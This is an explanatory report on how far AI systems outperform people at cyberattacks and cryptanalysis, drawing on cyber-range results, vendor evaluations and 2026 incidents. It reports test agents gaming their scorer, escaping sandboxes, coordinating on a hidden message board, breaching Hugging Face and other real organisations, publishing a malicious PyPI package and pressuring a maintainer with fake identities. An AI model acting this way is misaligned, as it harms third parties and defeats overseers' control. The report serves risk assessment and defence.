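AISI spent five months building its newest range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. It has stronger protections and, unlike AISI's older ranges, no route that its designers put there for the attacker to find. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

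In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had solved the Zero Energy range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The models were told only their goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen models do in its earlier ranges.

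GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At $60 an hour, $168 would pay for less than three hours of a professional's time. A professional who could do the job at all would almost certainly need longer than that, so the result is strong evidence for (a). It could also be evidence for (b), but only if skilled people had tried the same range and failed, and the published success rates compare models only with each other.

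The conditions favoured the models in several ways:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work.
- The network had automated protection but no security team watching it.
- One of the standard Windows protections was off, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, though they still had no passwords.

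The first of these matters little for a superintelligence, which might not have such safeguards. The missing security team matters much more. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, said the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

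Other evidence suggests that AI systems are weak at avoiding detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on individual tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion tasks it scored 52%, compared with 51% for Sol. This weakness may not last, since developers may not have trained the models much for evasion.

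### What OpenAI means by Critical

OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI sorts its models by how much harm they could do, and at the Critical level it requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. A model reaches this level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown vulnerabilities of every severity in many well-protected, real, critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, when given only a general goal.

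In OpenAI's own tests, Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that measures how well models turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

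The level is defined by what a model can do with suitable tools and access, with no comparison to people. Skilled people also find unknown vulnerabilities and attack hardened targets. The designation therefore supports (a), because the model needs nobody to guide each step, but it provides little evidence for or against (b) or (c).

OpenAI graded its own model, which is a reason for caution, though the bias could go either way. A company might exaggerate a model's power to impress customers, or play it down to avoid delays. OpenAI did delay parts of this release. Its assessment also has some outside support. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI considers the models' behaviour in Zero Energy consistent with it. Irregular, however, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two findings may not conflict, since "hardened" has no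 agreed meaning and Zero Energy had no security team.

Self-grading is a bigger concern when a company tests how its model behaves. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But in other testing, Astra did attempt attacks on the supply chain, meaning software that many other people install. It targeted people who maintain open-source software, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

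Both results could be right, because a model may behave differently in different situations. But a clean result on OpenAI's own test doesn't show how Astra would behave elsewhere. Neither result compares a model with people, so neither directly supports any of the three claims.

### Unknown vulnerabilities in real software

Judging AI systems by the new flaws they find in real software avoids the problem of testing them on artificial networks. In April 2026, Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of vulnerabilities. The blog post *AI cyber capabilities cross the 32 step attack line* notes that most of the evidence came from the company, with little public detail. Anthropic did act as if it believed the claim, launching an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Sceptics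 replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks.

Microsoft published a more modest number in December. Two business leaders quoted in Khaleej Times' *AI cyberattacks threaten global banking networks with unprecedented fraud* (2026) describe a research paper in which Microsoft used AI to identify 266 unknown vulnerabilities, all since fixed. The fixes make this stronger evidence than a claim alone, because engineers presumably confirmed each flaw before fixing it.

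AI also appears to be helping Microsoft find more flaws in its own products. Microsoft's October 2026 security update fixed a record 1,413 vulnerabilities (Kovacs, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*, 2026). KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counted 5,552 flaws in Microsoft products by the end of November, 4.7 times as many as in 2025. According to Punto Informatico's *Windows 11*, Microsoft attributes much of the increase to a scanner that uses more than 100 AI agents, and its engineers check the fixes that the AI writes.

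This is better evidence for (b) than the simulations are. Windows 10 has about 50 million lines of code. A person who carefully read 500 lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need 50 years to read it once, so no single person could search all of it in a few months.

Whether the jump in flaws Microsoft found supports (c) depends on how much AI the human baseline group can use. If the group doesn't have much AI, the jump hints at (c), because Microsoft was already a large, organised group looking for flaws in 2025 and found far fewer then. However, Microsoft may also have hired more people or changed how it counts. If the group may use AI, the jump can't support (c), because an organised group with AI produced it.

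More flaws haven't clearly meant more attacks. KBY Technologies found that Microsoft had marked 21 of its 2026 flaws as exploited, compared with 23 in 2025. Attackers were already using only one of November's 1,093 flaws, according to Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). But it also reports that exploits are up 70% on 2025, apparently across a wider set of software. Defenders may be finding most of the flaws first, or attackers may need only a few flaws and some of their attacks may go unnoticed.

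### What an attacker still needs

However intelligent the attacker is, a software attack needs a flaw that exists, that the attacker can reach, and that nobody has fixed yet.

Schneier argues that there will always be a flaw. He cites the mathematician Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent mathematical system powerful enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Schneier believes that something similar is true of systems in general. His claim is a fair observation about large programs, but Gödel's theorem doesn't support it. The theorem doesn't show that any particular program has a flaw, and people have proved that some programs are free of whole classes of flaws.

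In formal verification, a programmer writes down exactly what a program should do and then proves mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that the code does it. Even a superintelligent system could not find a mistake that such a proof rules out. The best-known verified program is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers completed the proof for about 8,700 lines of code in 2009, after roughly 20 person-years of work.

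The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works as described and that the developers wrote down the right requirements. It also can't stop somebody from logging in with a stolen password. Windows 10 is more than 5,000 times as long as seL4, so verifying it at the same rate would take over 100,000 person-years, and probably longer because its parts interact. AI that writes proofs could greatly reduce this work, which would help defenders a lot, but most software in use today has no such proof.

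The second requirement is reaching the flaw. Some power stations, laboratories and military bases keep their most important computers on networks with no connection to the internet. A system with a laptop can't attack these directly, even if it knows every flaw in them. Isolation can still fail. Stuxnet, a program that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant whose control computers weren't on the internet. Most experts attribute it to the American and Israeli governments, which had far more resources than a system with only a laptop. Something had to carry the program onto the plant's isolated network, and a system that starts with only an internet connection would need a person or a device to do the same.

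Most organisations can't disconnect everything, because their staff and customers need access, but they can disconnect a lot. The NCSC advises them to take services off the internet when they don't need to be there, and to remove old systems that nobody can update or monitor. These measures work against any attacker, however skilled, because they remove targets.

The third requirement is time. Once a software maker publishes a fix, or patch, attackers can study it to learn what the flaw was and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. The NCSC wants companies to install patches within hours, but Punto Informatico reports that many take over a month.

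Suppose a program has 100 flaws, all equally easy to find, and its maker fixes 90. An attacker who had found ten at random before the fixes would have about a two in three chance of knowing at least one that still works. If the maker fixed 99, the chance would fall to one in ten. So most of the protection comes from fixing the last few flaws.

In practice, some flaws are easier to find than others, so an attacker and a software maker using the same AI will tend to find the same ones. This favours the maker, which also has the source code and can start looking before it releases the program. A superintelligence attacking people who had only today's AI would be in a much better position, because it could look for the flaws their tools miss. The laptop case usually imagines a world with only one superintelligence, where defenders would have a serious problem with any large program they can't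 verify or disconnect.

### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

Soldiers have a rule of thumb that an invading army needs to be three times as large as the one defending. Many people believe that the advantage is reversed for computers, and that attackers have the easier job. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collects nine arguments for each side from the research literature and asks how AI might change each of them:

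| Advantages of defenders | Advantages of attackers |
|---|---|
| They design the network | They need only one success |
| They can recover from attacks | They choose whom to attack |
| They can watch their own network | They choose when to attack |
| They can add resources locally | They choose their goals |
| Attackers must get through every defence | Targets are easy to find |
| There are more defenders than attackers | Defenders must keep systems running |
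| Attacks take time | Defenders have more bureaucracy |
| Attacks risk escalation | Defence has systematic weaknesses |
| Attackers lack legitimacy | Defence has systemic weaknesses |

Lohn considers several levels of AI, from today's systems to ones that overcome what now look like hard limits. He concludes that no single answer covers the whole field, since AI will improve some things for both attackers and defenders, worsen others and leave some unchanged. He calls his assessments of the individual arguments preliminary and doesn't try to settle which side has the advantage now.

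The argument that attackers need only one success is compatible with the argument that they must get through every defence, because a network may have many ways in and several layers behind each of them. If there are 100 ways in and each has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who tries them all has a 63% chance of getting in. If the attacker then faces five layers and has a 50% chance of passing each, the chance of passing all five is 3%. An attacker skilled enough to pass each layer 90% of the time would get through all five 59% of the time. Running many copies of an AI system therefore helps most with trying many ways in, while greater skill helps most with getting through the layers.

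Greater speed weakens the argument that attacks take time, and copies that are cheap to run weaken the argument that defenders outnumber attackers. Defenders' other advantages depend much less on intelligence. A bank can read the logs of its own network because it owns the network, and greater intelligence doesn't give an attacker that right. Defenders also have to keep systems running, and AI can't remove that duty. In November 2026, a mistake in one of Microsoft's own updates from July caused a two-day outage of Microsoft 365 for about 80% of customers, according to Help Net Security, which warns against installing patches without testing them first. Defenders with excellent AI could write a fix within minutes but still need longer to be sure it wouldn't break anything.

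Small organisations are most at risk. Lohn notes that they can't afford large teams of defenders or the most talented ones, while a bank can pay people to watch its network around the clock. An AI that watches a network cheaply could narrow that gap, but attackers may soon have the same technology. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that models anyone can download are four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks. Users can remove the safeguards from such models, and nobody can recall the copies. A company that takes more than a month to install a patch uses up a good part of the time before attackers can download a comparable model.

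## What AI agents did when they reached live systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. Anthropic and AISI then found that agents in their own security tests had attacked real organisations too.

The live systems were networks that people depended on, unlike cyber ranges, and their defenders didn't know of any test. But nobody gave human hackers the same job, so any comparison with people is indirect.

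### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. The set includes 198 tasks that no model has solved, and some of these may be impossible. The agents weren't supposed to be able to reach the internet or each other.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes how agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and how about 1,200 of them found an improvised message board. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there in five days, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

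Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any of their tasks. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got it, so about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, hoping to find clues about the scorer.

On July 10, an agent found 14 sets of login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. The next day, agents began running their own commands on the company's servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they took under 13 hours to go from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access in several parts of the network. By July 13 they had run code on 41 servers, copied four private code repositories, and taken private test files and credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports tens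 of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account of the incident, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). He thought it was fairly cautiously mapping out what it could do. Someone with the same access who wanted to hurt the company could have done more damage, for instance by deleting things.

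### Attacks during Anthropic's and AISI's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

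In all four incidents, the instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic has described three of them in detail:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** had to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs it attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It also deleted some records.
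- **An internal research model** lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been lucky.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems ran it, all of which Anthropic believes were security companies' scanners. One scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's live database.

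Each run involved one agent, working for between 10 and 34 hours.

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of a security challenge. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, using fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who decides what goes into it. The maintainer refused, and a member of the public who was also suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but says the margin of safety was narrow in several cases because it depended on people being careful.

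### Who noticed, and how long it took

| Activity | Who noticed | Delay | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, from July 11 | Hugging Face | Two days at most | Hugging Face cut off access on July 13, after many agents' runs had ended |
| OpenAI's agents on the internet, from July 8 | OpenAI | 11 days | OpenAI stopped the tests |
| Mythos 5's package on PyPI | PyPI's automatic security systems | About an hour | PyPI removed the package |
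| Anthropic's first three incidents, the earliest in April | Anthropic, reviewing old records | About three months for the earliest | The runs were already over |
| Anthropic's fourth incident, in January | Anthropic, reviewing old records | About seven months | The run was already over |
| AISI's agents, from July 25 | AISI's security team | Up to three days | AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert |

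Hugging Face detected the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. It disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

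OpenAI also had earlier warnings. On June 27, an alert led its staff to agents that were using a shared service as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the tests could continue. On July 4, the agents' activity knocked that service out. Staff found that somebody had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and made some fixes. The tests resumed on July 7, and the agents reached the internet the next day. The alarms worked in this case, but the people who responded didn't see how serious the problem was.

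No alarm may have gone off at the organisations that Anthropic's models attacked. Anthropic was able to contact two of the three it first identified, and neither had noticed the break-in, so neither could have acted to undo it.

OpenAI also had to clean up its own systems. On July 19, agents running a different model regained administrator access to them with keys earlier agents had left behind. Early on July 20, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts its models had created, disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages, and started rebuilding the affected systems. Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials, but nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of the data.

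### People who use AI to attack

Some people have deliberately used AI agents to attack real targets. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to the law firm Paul Weiss's summary of Anthropic's report, the attackers tricked Claude into treating the work as defensive testing, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic had noticed the campaign in mid-September and banned the accounts over about ten days.

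If Claude did 80% of the work, the same staff could run about five times as many operations as before, or about ten times as many if it did 90%. These figures are rough because shares of a hacking campaign are hard to define, and the people may have kept the hardest parts for themselves. Anthropic later noted that the group used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers do. The campaign stood out because an AI agent linked the stages together.

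AI also helps less skilled attackers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes an attacker who used AI to compromise network devices around the world. It compares the operation to an assembly line that lets less skilled workers produce at scale. The attacker, apparently through carelessness, left AI-written attack plans and details of victims on a publicly accessible server, which let Amazon study them.

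A joint warning from the NSA, the FBI and other American agencies describes an earlier stage of attack. According to PC Gamer's *This is not a theoretical risk—it is an active threat*, attackers are using AI-written scripts to study industrial controllers in the United States and develop ways to attack them.

### Could a skilled human team have done the same?

One competent person, given the time, could almost certainly have done most of what Anthropic's models did in the Anthropic incidents. The company says that in the three incidents it first reported, the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

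Hugging Face was a harder target. The agents used unreported flaws, both in the company's systems and in the service that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Good human hackers also find such flaws. The Chinese military's theft from Equifax was far larger. The 13 hours are impressive but not unheard of, since human criminals often get from the first machine they control to a second within an hour. OpenAI wrote in its own report that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", though it thinks they make attackers much more capable.

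So the incidents are good evidence for claim (a), that AI systems can do what skilled people do, faster or with less human work. They are weak evidence for claim (b), that AI systems can do what no single person could. One person couldn't have followed hundreds of leads at once for three days without sleep, but it isn't clear that the break-in required this.

### Whether the number of agents made the difference

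Wijk and colleagues think the agents on the message board reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time. Some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own tasks so that the others could learn from the results, a risk that an agent working alone can't take often.

But these milestones were mostly progress towards cheating on the test. In the attack on Hugging Face, a few agents seem to have taken the decisive steps. One found the first way to extract data, another was the first to run commands on the servers, and OpenAI attributes the main chain of break-ins to a single agent. Most of the 700 agents joined after the first way in had been found, and many repeated what others had done.

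The extra agents could still have made a discovery more likely. If each agent had an independent 1% chance of finding a way in, at least one of 700 agents would find one 99.9% of the time. But their chances weren't independent, because the agents ran on just two models and read each other's messages, so they would often have tried the same things. The agent that handed out much of the work complained of "too many duplicate efforts".

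To find out how much the number of agents helped, someone would need to repeat the attack on a copy of the network with one, ten and 700 agents. For a fair comparison, the single agent would also need as much compute as the 700 had combined.

Copies clearly weren't necessary against weaker targets. Single agents carried out all of the break-ins that Anthropic found.

### What the agents gained, and what stopped them

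The agents gained access, data, credentials and the temporary use of other people's computers. None of these reports describes an agent that made money, hired anybody or set up a lasting copy of itself outside the company that was testing it. This is weak evidence that the agents couldn't do these things, because most of them were only trying to pass a test.

To publish its package, Mythos 5 needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, and the email providers it tried required a phone number. It couldn't find a free number, so it tried several ways of getting money to pay for one, all of which failed. Eventually it found an email provider that didn't ask for a number. It started trying to sign up at around its 85th action and published the package at around its 1,400th. A person at the same computer could have typed in their own phone number and finished in a few minutes.

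This is only one attempt by one model, and a better system might find the free email provider much sooner. But it is a small example of a step Karnofsky's argument depends on, which is that a system has to turn access into money to grow from one copy into many. This model had broken the rules of its test and reached the open internet, but it still couldn't pay for a phone number.

The agents at Hugging Face also fell short of their goal, finding little that helped them fool the scorer. The attack slowed on July 12, partly for that reason and partly because many agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators, had ended by that morning.

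Several barriers held at least partly:

- The open-source maintainer refused the malicious code. At Hugging Face, an agent proposed a change to one of the company's private repositories, but it never reached a released product.
- Limits on permissions stopped some agents. One that had taken over a Hugging Face server asked for wider access with that server's credentials, and the system refused. Other agents got further by other routes.
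- PyPI removed the malicious package automatically, though one hour was long enough for 15 systems to run it.
- The phone number requirement delayed Mythos 5 by hundreds of actions, even though its designers probably had spammers in mind.

The approvals that held were for changes to software. None of the agents is known to have tried to get a bank to release a payment, for example, so we can't tell from the incidents how well that kind of approval would hold.

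### Early signs or ordinary negligence

Some people blame the incidents mainly on negligence. Users left their login details in public, companies had weak passwords, and testers left connections open. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that one outside partner built all four tests in which Anthropic's models got out, and concludes that the problem lies in how companies buy and run such tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) similarly stresses that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings.

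Others see early signs of much greater reach. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack calls it a major warning shot that might be the last one we get.

Anthropic has partly moved away from the first view. In July it called its incidents closer to operational failures than model failures. It now thinks its models were also reckless and reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that their targets were real. That changes the explanation of why the models attacked, but gives no new evidence of how good they were at it. As evidence of ability, the incidents still fit the negligence view well, because the targets were weak.

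Better passwords and a quicker response from OpenAI might have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but the agents also found previously unknown flaws and used them one after another against a company that was watching its network. Hugging Face was a real company with defenses, though OpenAI may be generous in calling the systems they attacked hardened. Hugging Face processes files that strangers upload, which gives an attacker more to work with than a network that accepts little from outside.

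The negligence view is also only partly reassuring, because if carelessness is common, a system that can find most of it could get into many organisations without ever beating a good defence. Anthropic's research model scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company. A person who spent ten minutes on each target would need 1,500 hours, although human hackers also use programs to scan for weak targets. The system would still only get into careless organisations, which may or may not include the ones that control a lot of money or power.

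Later evidence could help decide between the two views. Negligence was the main cause if the incidents mostly stop once companies close the open connections, replace the weak passwords and act on alarms, but not if agents keep getting in through flaws that nobody knew about. The most useful test would put the same agents against a network with no exposed passwords and a security team that is on duty and allowed to respond. It would also help to know what criminals with similar models do after they get in, since they, unlike the agents in these tests, would be trying to make money.

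## Whether encryption would hold against a much better mathematician

The agents in the July incidents got in through exposed passwords and software flaws, so they didn't need to break any encryption. Breaking it would have been far more useful to them, because encryption protects nearly everything valuable that crosses the internet. Greater intelligence might also matter more for breaking encryption than for anything else, because encryption is mathematics, and a system could work on it without persuading anybody or waiting for a delivery.

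### What encryption and signatures protect

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. In symmetric encryption, both sides share one key. The most common symmetric method, or cipher, is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted in 2001.

Public-key cryptography gives each user two keys, one secret and one public. Two strangers can use it to agree on a shared key over an open connection. A user can also sign a file with the secret key, and anybody can check this digital signature with the public key. The check fails if even one character of the file has changed.

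When a clerk logs in to a bank's website, the browser checks a digital signature to confirm that it has reached the real bank, and encryption hides the password in transit. A phone installs only updates that carry the maker's signature, and banks use similar checks on payment orders. Someone who could forge signatures could therefore pass off their own software as an update, or send a bank an order that appeared to come from its customer.

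### Trying every key

The simplest attack is to try every key until one works. This was once practical against DES, an older cipher with 56-bit keys, meaning strings of 56 zeros and ones. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in less than three days.

Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, and AES keys have at least 128 bits. Suppose a machine could try 10^18 keys a second, fast enough to go through every DES key in under a tenth of a second:

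- There are 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38.
- 3.4 × 10^38 ÷ 10^18 = 3.4 × 10^20 seconds.
- That is about 10^13 years, or ten trillion.

A million such machines would still need about ten million years to try every key, and on average would find the right one after about five million. Karnofsky's computing budget could support 30 million data-centre chips. Even if each chip tested 10^15 keys a second, which is far more than it could, they would need about 360 million years to try every key.

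A large quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum physics to speed up certain calculations, could in principle search 128-bit keys in about 2^64 steps. Nobody has built one, and AES also supports 256-bit keys, which would raise the number of steps back to about 2^128.

So speed and copies alone are not enough. An attacker needs a shortcut, a method that finds the key without trying most of the possibilities. Shortcuts matter a great deal for RSA, a widely used public-key system. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can find those primes can work out the secret key. Trying possible divisors one at a time would be hopeless, but mathematicians know much faster methods. This is why RSA keys usually have 2,048 bits or more, while 128 bits are enough for AES.

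Speed and copies could still help a system look for a shortcut, since it could try more ideas. We can calculate how long a key search takes, but not how long it would take to find a shortcut that may not exist.

### Proof and conjecture

Nobody has proved that AES, RSA or any other cipher or public-key system in common use has no shortcut for breaking it. A general proof would be hard to get, because proving that even one public-key system resists every efficient attack would also settle P versus NP, an unsolved problem with a $1 million prize. P versus NP is, roughly, the question of whether every puzzle whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve.

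Cryptographers instead prove that one problem is at least as hard as another. One important problem is Learning With Errors, or LWE. Given enough equations like 3x + 5y = 31, anyone can find x and y. LWE has hundreds of unknowns and adds a small random error to each answer, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve it. In 2005 the computer scientist Oded Regev proved that anyone who could solve LWE could also use a quantum computer to solve hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. But those lattice problems might have an efficient solution too. *Beyond LWE* (Fernandez, 2026) therefore calls it a conjecture that LWE is hard for quantum computers, based on proofs like Regev's and the study of known attacks.

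The conjectures behind symmetric ciphers look safer than those behind public-key systems. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, argues that symmetric ciphers are robust because their designers can make them as messy as they like. Public-key systems can't be so messy, because they need a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse without the secret key. Only a handful of known mathematical objects work this way. Green thinks too few people have studied even the old ones, like RSA, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

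The one exception is the one-time pad, in which the two sides share a random key as long as the message and use it only once. Any message of the same length could have produced the same scrambled text, so three scrambled letters could equally stand for "yes", "cat" or "war". The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that the scrambled text reveals nothing about the message except its length, so even a superintelligence could not read it without the key.

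People rarely use one-time pads, because both sides must already have the key. Two banks could exchange a drive full of random numbers by courier, but a first-time visitor to an online shop shares no key with it. Reusing a pad also makes it insecure. The Soviet Union did this in the 1940s, and American codebreakers read parts of thousands of its messages. Nor does a pad prevent tampering. An attacker who knows that a certain digit in a payment order is a 1 could change it to a 9 without knowing the key. Other methods with the same kind of proof can catch such changes, but they use up more shared key.

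For everything else, the arithmetic of key search puts a firm limit on force and no limit on insight.

### A shortcut found in 60 hours

HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Then, in July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on it. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The researcher supervising the model knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices, which HAWK relies on. They mostly gave project advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the key idea too early, and another worked out how to use it.

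The attack exploits a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had used before. For HAWK-256, a small version, it cut the expected work from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to attack. The technical paper, *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* by Straznickas and Weis, shows that a key can be found by solving lattice problems with about half as many dimensions as an earlier method needed. Doubling the size of HAWK's keys would restore its strength, but HAWK would lose much of the efficiency that was the reason to choose it. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) reports that HAWK left NIST's process on 29 July, the day after Anthropic's announcement, and Fernandez adds that HAWK's own team withdrew it.

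Mythos had some help from earlier human work. In 2025, van Gent and Pulles showed in *HAWK* that anyone who knew a symmetry of this kind could at least halve the scheme's security, measured in bits, so the literature already described what to look for. Green points out that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics and combined well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. That makes the attack less impressive as an insight but not reassuring, because people may have been equally careless with those tools elsewhere.

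The result is good evidence for claim (a), that a system does what people could do but faster. It is also some evidence for (c), that a system beats organised groups, because a group of expert reviewers missed the attack. We don't know how many hours they spent looking for that symmetry, though, and in 2022 human mathematicians did more damage to two other NIST post-quantum candidates, breaking both completely. Breaking SIKE took an hour on a laptop, and Fernandez reports that breaking Rainbow, a finalist, took an average of 53 hours on a laptop at its lowest security level.

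The $100,000, a hundred times what the system in the laptop case starts with, also matters. On the broad reading of "same access", the person would get the same sum, which might pay a lattice specialist for most of a year.

### How far Mythos got with AES

Mythos made much less progress against AES. The cipher scrambles data in repeated rounds, ten for a 128-bit key, and cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds to learn how much security margin the full cipher has. Mythos made the best attack of its type on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster.

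Even this attack is only theoretical. It needs about 2^89 operations, and the attacker must first get the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice. At 10^18 messages a second, encrypting them would take over a million years. The attack does not affect the full ten-round cipher.

At first the model wouldn't try, responding that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. A researcher had to keep telling it to look for something new. It then worked almost entirely on its own and had generated about a billion tokens (pieces of text) by the time it finished.

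Mythos did far better against LEA, a less studied, 24-round cipher for low-power devices. The best published attack on 13 rounds needed 2^86 steps, while Mythos found one that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic says it does not yet fully understand the result. The full 24-round cipher remains unbroken, but the contrast with AES suggests that years of human study make a cipher harder for AI to attack.

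Mythos took a week to find the AES result, and two researchers who weren't cryptographers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves that the method was correct. Green thinks checking is the new bottleneck, because models are even better at producing results that look right than results that are right.

A system looking for ways to break encryption could test thousands of ideas without a human expert, because an attack that runs on an ordinary computer either recovers the key or doesn't. The Being with only human tools had to wait for experiments in most fields, but here it could run them itself.

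### The quantum algorithm of November 2026

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a fast way for a quantum computer to break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, another common public-key system. Today's quantum computers are far too small to break real keys this way. According to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), the largest number a quantum computer has factored without cheating is 15.

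Organisations are nevertheless replacing both systems, partly because somebody could record encrypted traffic now and read it later. In August 2024, NIST published three post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM sets up shared keys and ML-DSA makes signatures. Both use structured lattices, whose algebraic pattern makes the schemes efficient. SLH-DSA also makes signatures, but it uses hash functions, which turn any file into a short fingerprint and need no such pattern. By late October 2025, most human-initiated traffic through Cloudflare, a company that carries data for many websites, used post-quantum encryption.

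On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices with results from unreleased Claude models. One describes a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the method is asymptotically faster than earlier ones, meaning it is faster once keys are large enough. At the key sizes in use, it is far slower than existing attacks.

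A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose one attack takes 2^n steps against a key of size n, and another takes 2^1000 steps against a key of any size. The second is faster against every key larger than 1,000. Against a key of size 200, the first would take 2^200 steps and the second 2^1000, so neither is practical.

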